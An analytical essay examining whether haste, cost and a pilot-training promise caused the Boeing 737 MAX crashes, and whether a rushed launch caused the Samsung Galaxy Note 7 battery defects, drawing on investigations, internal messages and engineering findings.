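Bringing the delivery forward suggests haste, but Boeing may have done so because the work was going well and it had time to spare. The reasons Boeing's staff gave in June for leaving MCAS unchanged concerned how the aircraft would behave, not when it had to be ready. Establishing haste would require an email or meeting minutes in which someone weighed a redesign against the delivery date, as others at Boeing weighed design changes against training.

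### The simulator messages and factory warnings of 2018

Boeing employees' bluntest complaints about the schedule concern flight simulators. In February 2018 an employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the MAX simulator near London's Gatwick airport. He told a colleague that he wouldn't put his family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained on a MAX simulator and asked whether the colleague would, and the colleague answered "No". In April another employee wrote that the schedule "simply did not permit for any corrective actions" and that he had objected to the plan from the first day. In May an employee complained that managers were pressing ahead "regardless of the danger" and did not see that a delay would cost less.

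The House Committee released the messages in January 2020. Boeing replied that the simulators were working effectively and that the messages dated from early in the simulators' service life. Fortune (2020) noted that the simulator faults occurred after the MAX began flying commercially, and the Committee pointed out that all of these incidents happened roughly a year or more after certification.

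The design of MCAS was fixed by then, so this pressure could not have affected it. Poor simulators might have led to poor training, but the FAA did not require existing 737 pilots to use one before flying the MAX. The captain of the Ethiopian aircraft had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. The messages are good evidence that some people at Boeing put deadlines before quality in 2018. The habit may have been older, but the messages do not establish that.

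Edward Pierson's warnings raise a similar difficulty. Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established procedures. Outside the factory stood 38 unfinished aircraft. Pierson wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft, and he recommended stopping the production line so that workers could finish those 38 aircraft.

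Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before the schedule. When the two met in July, Pierson said the military would stop in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing did not stop the line. It was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated its profit at $12 million to $15 million on each, or at least $624 million a month at 52 aircraft. Pierson retired early in August. Within weeks the Seattle Times reported that the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule, and that managers had ruled out a pause because of its effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

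Boeing built both crashed aircraft at about this time, and Pierson wondered whether mistakes in the factory had contributed to the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which was sympathetic to him, found no evidence that the problems he identified had contributed. Pierson had not worked on the aircraft's design and had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. The Ethiopian case is less clear, because investigators disagreed about whether an electrical fault had caused the false reading. If it had, a mistake in the factory may have triggered the crash.

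Even so, every MAX left Renton with the same MCAS, and a perfectly assembled one would have responded to a false reading in the same way. Pierson's warnings were about how Boeing built aircraft, a problem that recurred in the door-plug accident of January 2024. They also concerned a different kind of pressure, because in 2018 Boeing was trying to deliver thousands of aircraft it had already sold, not to reach the market before a rival.

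### Was six years a rush?

Boeing denies that it developed the 737 MAX in haste. "A multiyear process could hardly be considered rushed," it told Gelles and colleagues, and it listed the dates of the launch, the firm configuration and the first completed aircraft. Its later account of the 737 family describes a "disciplined six-year schedule" and adds that Boeing took five years to design and deliver the 777 in the early 1990s, although that aircraft was entirely new.

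Some independent observers agree. In *April 2019 Letter*, Aboulafia (2019) argues that the six-year timeline shows no evidence of a rush and that the development budget was adequate, although those who think Boeing rushed often cite Aboulafia's own estimate of $10 billion against $3 billion. Aboulafia blames Boeing's culture and the long-standing rift between its engineers and managers. Thomas compares how long the MAX and other airliners took to reach their first flights. The table uses his dates, with exact ones from AirInsight for the MAX and the A320neo.

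| Aircraft | Type of design | Start | First flight | Months, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | New | 1978 | Early 1982 | 48 |
| 777 | New | Late 1989 | Early 1994 | Just over 48 |
| 737 NG | Derivative | 1993 | 1997 | 48 |
| A320neo | Derivative | December 2010 | September 2014 | 46 |
| 737 MAX | Derivative | August 2011 | January 2016 | 53 |

The MAX took the longest of the five. Thomas says the 787 was the exception among Boeing's aircraft because it had new materials and a new production system. Some of the starting dates are formal launches and others are the beginning of serious work, but shifting them by a few months would not make the MAX look hurried.

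However, measuring only to first flight leaves out the flight tests, which revealed the handling problem that led to the low-speed MCAS. Measuring to first delivery includes them. Boeing delivered the first MAX on 16 May 2017, about 68 months after launch, while Airbus took about 62 months to get the A320neo into service. (AirInsight's timeline gives January 2015 for the A320neo's entry into service, but lists it after December 2015, so the year must be 2016.) Both manufacturers took roughly 16 months from first flight to service, so Boeing did not obviously rush the final stage. It may have had more to do in that time, though, since AirInsight describes the A320neo as flying just like the older model.

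If Boeing was racing Airbus, it also lost. It launched the MAX nine months after the A320neo and delivered it about 16 months after its rival had entered service. Those dates fit a relaxed programme as well as they fit one in which people worked as fast as they could and still fell behind. Boeing delivered in May, earlier than it had once planned, but the only evidence that it had brought the date forward is AirInsight's entry for the promise of May 2016.

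The programme's total length is weak evidence of how much time went into safety analysis, because part of it may have been spent waiting. Thomas says that the engine makers set the pace for both the MAX and the A320neo, and that Boeing's hardest problem was fitting the new aircraft into a factory with almost 2,500 of the old model still to build. Any resulting delay would have helped the safety analysis of MCAS only if someone used the time for it. The total length also doesn't show how many people were working on the MAX, and Boeing was moving engineers between programmes.

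The timing of the work matters more for the crashes than the programme's total length. Boeing's leaders approved the low-speed MCAS on 30 March 2016, 55 months after the launch and a little over 11 months before certification. Engineers who find a problem that late have to solve it in the time that remains, and the earlier years are of little help to them. Boeing's figure of six years for the aircraft therefore overstates the time available for the software that brought two of them down.

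The length of the programme does count against haste in one respect. Boeing knew about its test pilot's ten-second reaction by November 2012. Because certification was more than four years away, a shortage of time is a poor explanation for Boeing's failure to test other pilots or revise the hazard rating.

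## The view that cost and a training promise did more harm than haste at Boeing

People who blame cost rather than haste point to Boeing's promise to airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would need only Level B training for the MAX, with no simulator time. The promise explains some of Boeing's choices better than haste does, such as presenting MCAS as part of an older function and rejecting equipment it already fitted to the 787.

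### The promise to airlines

The FAA decides how much training pilots need when they move from one version of an aircraft to another. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told congressional staff that Level B "was a design objective". In a May 2013 email, he set the training limit at 16 hours. The computer course that the FAA eventually approved took about two hours.

Airlines had good reason to want this. In January 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought it could take years to train them all in simulators.

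In December 2011, four months after launching the MAX, Boeing also backed the promise financially by agreeing to pay Southwest $1 million for each aircraft delivered if the airline's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the old and new models interchangeably. It also agreed to reimburse the cost of training beyond 10 hours if the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training. The Committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. That figure includes payments for 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, and without them it falls to $280 million. Even this may be too high, since pilots might still have been able to fly both models interchangeably after one simulator session.

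Boeing's engineers seem to have heard a simpler version. Rick Ludtke said his manager told him that Boeing had promised Southwest "$1 million per tail" if the FAA required simulator training (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019, *Boeing whistleblower*). Based on Moody's profit estimate, $1 million was only about 7 or 8 percent of what Boeing made on each aircraft. But other airlines had heard the same sales pitch. Leverkuhn, the programme's head, said losing Level B would have delayed the MAX's entry into service, and that the "larger impact" would have been compensating airlines. He and Teal said they had been largely unaware of the Southwest contract, so its exact terms probably mattered less to them than the general objective.

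Boeing advertised Level B training more than two years before the FAA provisionally approved it in August 2016. In March 2014, Boeing prepared slides for Ethiopian Airlines that said training would be limited to Level B, with a small note that certification was pending. That July, it announced in a press release, without a caveat, that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

Leverkuhn and Teal defended the objective as a matter of safety. Leverkuhn said a pilot might fly an older 737 from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which one he was in. This is a real benefit, and MCAS was an attempt to provide it. But the benefit depends on the two aircraft also behaving alike when something breaks, and MCAS could fail only on the MAX because older 737s did not have it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress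 that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in simulations.

### Effects on the design and the manuals

Any new feature on the aircraft, even one meant to improve safety, could put Level B at risk. In March 2014 a senior Boeing employee worried that some proposed alerts would jeopardise it, with "very severe consequences" for the programme. In November 2015 the chief technical pilot wrote that failing to get Level B for a new system that warned of excessive bank would be "a planet-killer for the MAX". He had earlier told a colleague that he would get the blame if Boeing lost Level B. An engineer quoted by Stubblefield thought there had been room for large improvements, but "the training differences held us back".

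The promise also affected Boeing's dealings with its regulator. In May 2015 the FAA group in Seattle that assessed pilot training complained in a memo that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training. The group listed six systems that might require more than Level B training and thought one of them would certainly need a full simulator. The FAA later accepted Boeing's answers on all six. Boeing still put some new systems on the MAX, but the promise gave it a reason to make each one look as familiar as possible.

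MCAS was among the systems that worried Boeing. In a May 2013 email, Teal named its effect on the autopilot as a training concern, although he later said he did not recall MCAS ever being one. Within about two weeks, Boeing employees met to discuss how MCAS would affect training and certification, and the meeting led them to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. Jacobsen (2024), a former FAA engineer, cited the minutes in Senate testimony as proof that Boeing had deliberately hidden MCAS. He said at least half a dozen experienced engineers in the FAA's Seattle office would have rejected the design at once. He had the hindsight of two crashes, and some FAA staff did know about MCAS, but the minutes are strong evidence that Boeing chose its words with training in mind.

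Cost and the training promise may also explain why Boeing took MCAS out of the pilots' manuals in March 2016. Describing it there would have added another difference between the MAX and the previous 737, and somebody would have had to decide whether pilots needed to learn it. There was at least a case for leaving out the original, high-speed MCAS, but it was much harder to justify leaving out the low-speed version that the programme's leaders had just approved.

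It is less clear that a simulator requirement would have prevented the crashes. The FAA group's list of six systems did not include MCAS, and the group's members did not learn how powerful MCAS had become until after the Lion Air crash. If they had insisted on simulator training in 2016, pilots would probably have practised with the six listed systems instead of MCAS. The training promise did more harm through what it discouraged Boeing from building and disclosing than through the loss of simulator time.

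Boeing kept defending Level B training after the MAX entered service, when money was still at stake but the launch date was not. In June 2017 the chief technical pilot complained in a message that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, "maybe because of their own stupidity". That month he also told another airline, whose name Boeing blacked out, that it would gain nothing from a three-hour simulator session. In December he boasted that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of training.

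### Synthetic airspeed

An airliner normally measures its speed through the air with pitot tubes, which face forward into the airflow. A computer compares the pressure in them with that of the surrounding air. A bird can damage a tube, and a small object can block it. Synthetic airspeed is a second estimate based on other instruments. Gates and colleagues list the aircraft's weight, its angle of attack and the position of its control surfaces among the inputs, while the House Committee lists satellite-based ground speed and an estimate of the wind.

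Boeing's algorithm is proprietary, but the physics behind such an estimate is simple. In steady, level flight the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, and lift depends on speed and angle of attack. Solving for speed gives:

V = √(2W / (ρ × S × C))

Here W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the area of the wing and C the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack until the wing nears a stall. If an angle-of-attack sensor reads too high, C comes out too high, and the calculated speed is too low and doesn't match the speed measured by the pitot tubes. A system meant to check airspeed can also reveal a bad angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees.

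Curtis Ewbank and the other engineers who wanted synthetic airspeed were studying accidents in which pilots had lost control, not MCAS. An internal Boeing document of March 2014, signed by a vice-president, counted 1,493 deaths on board Boeing aircraft in such accidents from 2002 to 2011. It noted that false airspeed data could set off a stick shaker that pilots could not cancel, and that the 737 was the only Boeing model that could not replace bad data on the display with good data. It recommended adding synthetic airspeed to the 737 NG and the MAX at the next suitable software update.

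In an internal complaint filed after the second crash, Ewbank said that managers refused the system twice because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", and that Teal then refused it a third time for the same reasons. Emails from February 2013 support the claim about training. In one, a technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard equipment would change an emergency checklist that pilots had to memorize, and would probably jeopardize Level B. Ludtke said the programme's leaders would not accept anything the aircraft didn't need in order to work or be certified.

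Ray Craig, the MAX's chief pilot until 2015, remembered it differently. He called Ewbank "very sharp" but said that Boeing always dealt with anything it considered a safety issue, and that synthetic airspeed had not been ready to install. Carlo Ruelos, the engineer who first championed the system, thought it was ready because the MAX had a more powerful air-data computer than the NG. If Craig was right that it wasn't ready, lack of time may have contributed to the refusal. But the 2014 document asked only for a future software update, which need not have delayed the first delivery.

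Whether the system would have helped either crew depends on what Boeing connected it to. As a display, it might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian pilots had already diagnosed the problem correctly, in the House Committee's view, so a clue would have done little for them. The 787's version is also designed to stop other systems from using angle-of-attack data that it identifies as false. A MAX version that did this for MCAS could have kept MCAS from activating on either flight. Ludtke thought there was "a very good chance" that it would have prevented the crashes, and Ruelos agreed.

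Ewbank was more careful, writing in his complaint that nobody could be certain that any particular version of synthetic airspeed would have prevented the accidents. The 737's version would have had to differ from the 787's, and when Boeing turned the idea down, it had not yet designed the form of MCAS involved in the crashes. Comparing the readings of the two existing angle-of-attack sensors would have been simpler and just as effective. Boeing's rejection of synthetic airspeed is therefore better evidence of how it made decisions than of what caused the crashes. In June 2020, Gates reported in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* that synthetic airspeed was among the improvements being considered for after the aircraft returned to service.

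### The merger and the money paid to shareholders

A longer version of the cost argument begins in 1997, when Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas. Critics say that managers from the smaller company taught Boeing to watch its costs and share price, and to update old aircraft instead of designing new ones. Peter Robison, a Bloomberg reporter, tells much of this story in *Flying Blind*, his book on the MAX. According to a Publishers Weekly review, he argues that a policy of "more for less" led Boeing to fix the 737's technical problems with software. The overruns on the 787 then made another new aircraft seem too risky.

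In *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety* (2025), Hopkins, a sociologist who has long studied industrial disasters, blames the crisis on a shift in the late twentieth century from engineering towards shareholder returns. One chapter covers inherent safety, the principle that designers should remove a hazard instead of adding a device to control it. MCAS was an added device, and an aircraft designed around larger engines might not have needed it. In *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (2025), he argues that the company's later attempt to reform itself by writing new values was misdirected.

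Hopkins thinks the problem goes well beyond Boeing. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Boeing’s failures illustrate fundamental flaws in modern business values* (2025) describes the managerial ideologies he criticizes as likely to exist in most companies created in the last 40 years. This may be true, but if so, something else must explain why the MAX crashed and most of these companies' products don't kill people. Boeing developed the 787 after the merger, under the same pressure from shareholders, and gave it synthetic airspeed. The 787 was a new design, with no earlier version for pilots to move from, so I put more weight on the training promise than on the company's general culture.

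The economist William Lazonick found that between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and paid $17.4 billion in dividends. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which funded his research, gives his totals for 1998 to 2018 as $61 billion in buybacks and $29.3 billion in dividends. Fortune compared $43.4 billion of buybacks over six years with $15.7 billion of research and development. Company insiders told the Financial Times (2019) that some of the money Boeing saved by fitting new engines to the 737 went into buybacks.

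These figures show how much money Boeing had left over, not its budget for safety work on the MAX. They count against any suggestion that it could not afford a safer aircraft. The buybacks came to more than four times Aboulafia's estimate for an entirely new aircraft, though in 2011 Boeing was still absorbing the 787's losses and could not have known how much cash it would have later. Lemme (2021), in *The 737 MAX*, says the programme ended up significantly over budget, which is some evidence that Boeing did not hold spending down.

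The evidence that Boeing underfunded safety work itself is more limited. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from avionics testing, for example, and Ewbank also said that managers were squeezing the engineering budget for new programmes. Neither is directly connected to MCAS, where the cheapest fix was to read a second sensor already on the aircraft. Cost pressure probably did more harm by giving managers a reason to avoid changes than by leaving engineers without the funds to make them.

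Boeing announced that from 2014 it would tie a significant part of executives' long-term pay to shareholder returns, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. This gave executives a personal reason to care about the share price, but it cannot explain why Boeing made the training promise, because the Southwest agreement was more than two years old by then.

### With two more years, or without the A320neo

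Boeing would almost certainly have made the same training promise if it had planned from the start to deliver the MAX in 2019 instead of 2017, since it made the promise when the first delivery was more than five years away. Southwest would still have had thousands of pilots to train, and simulator sessions would still have cost money.

Extra time might have made the promise easier to break, though. In February 2015 the chief technical pilot warned Leverkuhn and Teal that requiring training above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators. With two more years, Boeing's supplier could have built more. Airlines or Boeing would still have had to pay for the training, and Leverkuhn thought that cost mattered more than the simulator shortage.

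The absence of the A320neo would have made a bigger difference, because Boeing might not have re-engined the 737 at all. In February 2011 Boeing's chief executive, James McNerney, said he thought customers would wait for a new aircraft. Pilots would have had to train for an all-new design, and Boeing could hardly have marketed it as similar to the 737.

But if Boeing had re-engined the 737 for some other reason, it would probably have made much the same promise. Lemme shows that airlines wanted as little retraining as possible each time Boeing updated the 737. Craig recalled that the goal for the 737 NG, launched in 1993, was one day of training and no simulator. An airline executive told Boeing in that period to "put a lock on the cockpit". This was before the merger with McDonnell Douglas, so the idea cannot have come from the merger either. The $1 million penalty is harder to explain.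 Southwest had urged Boeing to re-engine the 737 and was reportedly annoyed when American got the first deal. The threat from Airbus may have given Southwest more bargaining power, but nobody has documented that negotiation.

Airbus was already selling the original A320 in the 1990s, so Boeing would have faced competition even without the A320neo. Boeing would also have kept the advantage it had always had among its existing customers. An airline with 737 pilots would have had to retrain them if it switched to Airbus, but not if it bought the MAX. Every safety feature that threatened Level B training reduced that advantage, whatever the delivery date. Competition can therefore reduce safety margins even when both companies have plenty of time.

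Pressure from airlines can also lead to a design that requires more training. When Boeing planned the 747-400 in the 1980s, it wanted to keep the old instruments, and Cathay Pacific agreed because this would minimize training. Other airlines had seen the modern cockpits of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus aircraft, and they pressed Boeing until it fitted one. Those airlines were willing to pay for the training, while Southwest wanted to avoid it. Because the FAA ruled on training only after evaluating the aircraft in flight, Boeing had nearly five years after signing the agreement to design the MAX to get the ruling it needed.

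## Whether the race with Apple caused the first Note 7 battery defect

The defect in the first Note 7 batteries was a bent piece of foil that shows up on an X-ray. Samsung SDI, Manufacturer A in Exponent's findings, made these batteries, and Samsung Electronics held a 20 percent stake in the company. Press reports that Samsung had rushed to beat the iPhone came out in September 2016, four months before Exponent explained the bent foil. Even if Samsung did rush, the rush may not have caused the defect.

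### From a bent corner to a fire

Samsung SDI's cramped pouch damaged the windings of the negative electrode in the corner nearest the negative tab, the metal strip that connects that electrode to the outside of the cell. White called this damage "unintended" and the "most likely" cause of the fires, and said it could lead to a short circuit in several ways during normal charging and use.

The simplest way for the bent edge to cause a short circuit is mechanical. The electrodes swell and shrink as a battery charges and discharges, and the bent edge stretches the separator beside it. If the separator fails, the electrodes touch.

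Another possible cause is lithium plating. Lithium ions normally move into the graphite of the negative electrode as the cell charges, but where the electrode is damaged, some of the lithium can collect on the surface as metal. The metal can grow into thin spikes called dendrites, which may pierce the separator. Loveridge, Remy, Kourra and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into the Galaxy (Note 7)*, studied this possibility at Warwick University with a phone they bought shortly after the recall. X-ray scans showed that the windings of its Samsung SDI cell were folded over at the corner, and when they unrolled the cell, they found cracks in the negative electrode's coating at the folds. They had only one phone, and it had not caught fire, so they could show that the conditions for plating existed but not that plating had started any of the fires.

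Once a short circuit heats the cell to about 100°C, a protective film on the electrodes starts to break down. The reactions that follow release more heat and large volumes of flammable gas, and the lithium cobalt oxide in the positive electrode can give off oxygen.

The separator was also very thin. Loveridge and colleagues measured a plastic layer of less than 5 micrometres with a ceramic coating of about 1 micrometre on each side, while one widely available separator is 25 micrometres thick. UL examined ten phones with each supplier's battery and found thinner separators than in earlier devices. AnandTech wrote that UL found the separator too thin in some samples, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7’s Fiery End*, all of the batteries had the problem. A thin separator leaves less material to keep the electrodes apart once one has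 bent, though it would not cause the bending.

### Was the phone also at fault?

Samsung reproduced the fires by charging and discharging 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries in a purpose-built facility. Its engineers tried wired and wireless charging, turned fast charging on and off, and removed the back cover. They also measured the iris scanner's current and checked whether apps were drawing too much. None of these tests revealed a fault in the phone, according to Electronic Design's *Damage Control* (2017).

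Samsung also said that batteries tested on their own failed at about the same rate as complete phones, according to Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017). This is good evidence that the phone was not to blame, since nothing presses on a battery on a test bench, but its strength depends on how many batteries failed. Nadim Maluf, the chief executive of the battery company Qnovo, told Electronic Design that fewer than 50 Note 7s in a million had failed. At that rate, Samsung could expect only one or two failures among 30,000 batteries, too few for a useful comparison unless its tests were much harsher than ordinary use.

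Samsung had an interest in the result and had hired the three outside firms, so its investigation is worth comparing with two that it did not commission. Those two disagree about the phone.

Instrumental, a company that sells inspection equipment to manufacturers, took a Note 7 apart before Samsung announced its findings. *Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Teardown* (Shedletsky, 2016) reported that the battery had no room to swell and that the phone could squeeze it even in normal use. According to a follow-up article, *Beyond the Teardown* (Shedletsky, 2016), the phone had 5.60 mm of depth for the battery and the parts stacked with it. The charging coil took up 0.45 mm and the adhesive 0.10 mm, which left 5.05 mm for the battery. By a common rule of thumb, a battery needs about 10 percent extra space for swelling, so a new one should have been about 4.59 mm thick. The one in the phone measured 5.05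 mm, which filled the space.

Shedletsky had bought the phone second-hand, and its battery may already have swollen a little. The bigger limitation is that the engineers did not open the battery, for their own safety, so they could not have seen the bent electrode. They could show that the battery fit tightly in one phone, but not that the tight fit had caused any fires.

The South Korean government began its own investigation in October 2016. The Korea Testing Laboratory examined 14 burned phones, 46 unburned ones and 169 batteries, along with two badly swollen sets of phones and batteries from Samsung. Yoon (2017), in *Gov't confirms Note 7 probe findings*, reported that the laboratory found the same crushed corner in Samsung SDI's batteries. The laboratory also checked the phone's power controls, the battery's protection circuit, external pressure and the space for the battery, and found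 nothing abnormal.

The government's standards agency admitted that it could not test phones on Samsung's scale. A few dozen phones are too few to measure a failure rate of 50 in a million, but enough to find a deformity that many cells share. The Korean investigators also had burned phones to examine, and Instrumental did not. I think the investigators, Exponent and the Warwick researchers make a strong case that the fault was inside the battery. Shedletsky may still have been right that the phone left too little room for swelling, which could have caused trouble later.

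The battery's fit in the phone is easy to confuse with the electrodes' fit in the battery pouch. When the US recall began in September 2016, the CPSC chairman said the battery was slightly too big for its compartment, which sounds like Instrumental's explanation. White found that the electrodes were too big for the pouch. A phone with more room for the battery would not have corrected that unless Samsung SDI had also used a larger pouch.

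### The reports of a rush to beat Apple

Samsung had little competition in large, expensive phones until Apple released the iPhone 6 Plus in 2014. The following year Samsung introduced its new Note in August instead of September, a few weeks ahead of Apple's next phone, but still lost market share. In December 2015 it replaced the head of its mobile division with Koh Dong-jin. Lee and Lee give this history as background to their account of the rushed launch. The table shows which of their unnamed sources made each claim.

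| Claim | Source, as Bloomberg described it |
|---|---|
| Executives brought the launch forward because they expected a dull iPhone | "People familiar with the matter" |
| They approved a date ten days earlier than in 2015 | One of those people |
| Samsung pushed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines | Another person with direct knowledge |
| Samsung pushed suppliers harder than other customers did | A person with direct knowledge |
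| Samsung's staff repeatedly changed specifications and work flow | One supplier |
| A phone carrier had the usual amount of time for its tests | An executive at the carrier |

These descriptions cover at least four people and perhaps six or more, since some may refer to the same person. Those who commented under their own names were outsiders, including professors and market analysts. Samsung unveiled its phones on 13 August 2015 and 3 August 2016, which confirms the ten-day difference, but the reason for the change is harder to confirm.

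In Toh's Reuters report, published two weeks before Bloomberg's, the unnamed Samsung executive who mentioned a tight schedule also said that the company's production engineers were normally very good at handling design changes but were under growing strain, partly from new materials. Samsung SDI declined to comment on a Korean news report that it had struggled to fill orders on time. If that report was accurate, it would be much more direct evidence of pressure on the people who made the defective battery.

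Samsung's assurance that it releases products only after proper testing is at most evidence of what the company believed, since any company in the middle of a recall would be expected to say this and the testing had missed the defect. An anonymous complaint about long hours is also weak evidence of a design error, and Lee and Lee themselves note that a scramble before a launch is not unusual.

Ten days also seems too short to matter much. Toh reported a bigger change, of about a month since 2015, for both the Galaxy S and the Note, but Samsung had already moved the Note from September to August in 2015. Most of that month therefore came out of an earlier phone's schedule, and Samsung's engineers met that deadline. The ten days are also the gap between the phones' unveilings, not between their factory deadlines.

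The carrier's executive said his team had started testing the phone in May, about three months before it went on sale. The team focused on the antenna and data speeds and did not find the battery problem. The May testing suggests that Samsung had working phones well before the launch, but not that those phones had the final battery.

The changing specifications may be more serious than the ten days. One conjecture is that Samsung asked for more capacity late in development, and Samsung SDI enlarged the electrodes without redesigning the pouch. Haste would then explain the defect quite directly. Lee and Lee do not say what their supplier made or which specifications changed, and they report that the phone's new features were already on Samsung's product road map. Testing the conjecture would require dated drawings of the cell and the pouch, and a record of when Samsung settled on the battery's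 capacity.

There is good reason to believe that Samsung was under launch pressure in 2016, but much less reason to believe that this pressure caused the first battery defect, a pouch that was too small.

### A large battery in a thin phone

Samsung gave the Note 7 a battery of 3,500 milliampere-hours, a measure of how much charge it holds. That was about 17 percent more than the previous Note's 3,000, and the iPhone 7 Plus had 2,900. A manufacturer can increase capacity by making the battery bigger or by fitting more energy into the same space. The second approach can directly reduce the safety margin. UL's *Safeguarding Batteries White Paper* (2018) explains that a thinner separator leaves room for more of the material that stores energy.

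Koh accepted some responsibility for this. "We provided the target for the battery specifications," he said in a statement published by Comms Business. Qichao Hu, who ran the battery developer SolidEnergy, told Consumerist that Samsung was "really pushing the boundaries" with its thin separators. Hu thought a safer phone would have been either bulkier, with a removable, hard-cased battery, or thin with a shorter battery life. SolidEnergy was developing batteries that store more energy, so he knew the problem well but also had a commercial interest in it.

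This explanation still involves Apple. Shedletsky argued that a smaller battery would have solved the problem but would have given the Note 7 a shorter battery life than both the previous Note and the iPhone 7 Plus. Samsung could have felt pressure to compete on battery life however much time it had. A later launch would have helped only if Samsung had used the time to choose a smaller battery or make a large one safe.

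A good objection to blaming the thin design is that the replacement batteries went into the same phone. Exponent found nothing wrong with the pouches of Manufacturer B's cells, although its later cells had defective welds. If one supplier could make a pouch with enough room, the phone's size did not force the other to make one with too little.

Samsung's other phones support the same conclusion. iFixit, which takes devices apart to assess how easy they are to repair, found that the later Galaxy S8+ had the same battery capacity as the Note 7 and very similar spacing around the battery. The Galaxy S7 Edge had slightly more capacity. Samsung said after its investigation that it would leave more space around its batteries, but the change was evidently small enough that iFixit thought the S8+ design was much like the Note 7's.

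Samsung also resold the Note 7 as the Note Fan Edition. iFixit compared one battery from each version and concluded that the newer battery was probably smaller, which suggests that Samsung thought extra margin was worthwhile. But a company trying to win back customers might shrink the battery out of caution even if the original size had been workable.

Trying to fit a large battery into a thin phone probably left Samsung SDI less room for error. That doesn't explain why Samsung SDI made the error, or why nobody caught it.

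### Which tests would have found the defect

Phone batteries sold through the big US carriers must pass tests at a laboratory approved by the CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. The tests follow the IEEE 1725 standard, which covers battery pack construction and charging controls, among other things, according to Electronic Design's *Samsung tested batteries in house, Note 7 banned from U.S. commercial aircraft* (2016). Samsung used its own approved laboratory. The CTIA told the Wall Street Journal that no other phone maker did this, Fortune (2016) reported.

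A manufacturer's own laboratory is less independent than an outside one, much like the Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA. But IBTimes UK's *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab* notes that Samsung had tested its batteries this way since 2009, so it did not adopt the practice as a shortcut to beat the iPhone 7. A Samsung spokesperson said the laboratory had found no problem with the phones, and an outside laboratory applying the same standard might not have found one either.

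Part of the difficulty was that so few phones burned. If each phone has a probability p of catching fire during a test, the chance of seeing at least one fire among n phones is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If Maluf's figure of 50 in a million is an upper limit for p, a test of 1,000 phones would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing a fire. Samsung would have needed to test about 60,000 phones for a 95 percent chance. Harsher tests could raise p and reduce the number needed, but using ordinary phones for another ten days would probably have found nothing.

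Looking inside the battery would have been far more effective. The damaged corner was so common that scanning or cutting open a handful of cells should have revealed it. The scans did not take long once the fires prompted engineers to look. The Note 7 went on sale on 19 August, and Samsung officials told Consumerist and other outlets that they had found the flaw before 15 September.

An inspector could have found a bent electrode without recognizing the danger, since nearly all of these batteries worked. But if the damage was unintended, an inspector comparing the cell with its design should at least have asked about it. Exponent's findings do not cover what Samsung SDI inspected before the launch, so someone may have seen the bent corner and thought it harmless.

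Time may have mattered more for other tests. Shedletsky wrote that some battery tests take as long as a year and that engineers need thousands of batteries to get significant results. Repeated charging over months could have worn through the separator in enough cells to expose the problem. Shedletsky also suggested that Samsung's manufacturing process might have changed during development, so that the last batteries did not get the same testing as the first. If so, haste would have weakened the testing, but fitting in a year-long test would have required changing the schedule by much more than ten days.

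South Korea's standards agency blamed quality control. It said the battery makers and Samsung could have prevented the fires with stronger process controls, and noted that the country's safety tests took place only before mass production began, Yoon reported. Tests at that stage can miss a fault that first appears in mass production, or one that is present from the start if nobody opens the battery.

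## Why each product failed a second time

Tests before mass production might also have missed the second Note 7 defect, because the replacement supplier's first batteries seem to have been sound. Samsung removed one fault from its phones, then shipped phones with a different one. By contrast, the fault that brought down Lion Air flight 610 was still in every 737 MAX when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. Boeing was still rewriting the software, and until it finished, the company and the FAA were relying on pilots to cope with the fault.

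### The exchange of Note 7 phones

Samsung announced the exchange programme on 2 September 2016, two weeks after the Note 7 went on sale. It had correctly blamed Samsung SDI's batteries. The replacement phones used batteries from Amperex Technology, which AnandTech identifies as Exponent's "Manufacturer B". Replacements began to burn less than six weeks after the announcement. Samsung ended production and sales on 10 October by its own account, or 11 October according to AnandTech. The second US recall followed on 13 October. By January 2017 Samsung had recovered 96 percent of the roughly 3 million phones it had sold.

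The second defect was in the ultrasonic weld that Amperex used to attach the positive electrode's tab. White found that poor control of the welding process left sharp, relatively tall burrs on the tab, directly opposite the copper foil of the negative electrode. As the electrodes swelled and shrank in normal use, they pushed the burrs into the foil. In some failed cells, the burrs were tall enough to reach across the gap to the foil. The resulting short circuit heated the cell, and if the battery was highly charged, thermal runaway followed.

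Some cells also lacked the protective tape that should have covered the tab. These cells still had a separator, according to AnandTech, but the tape was an extra barrier against this kind of short circuit.

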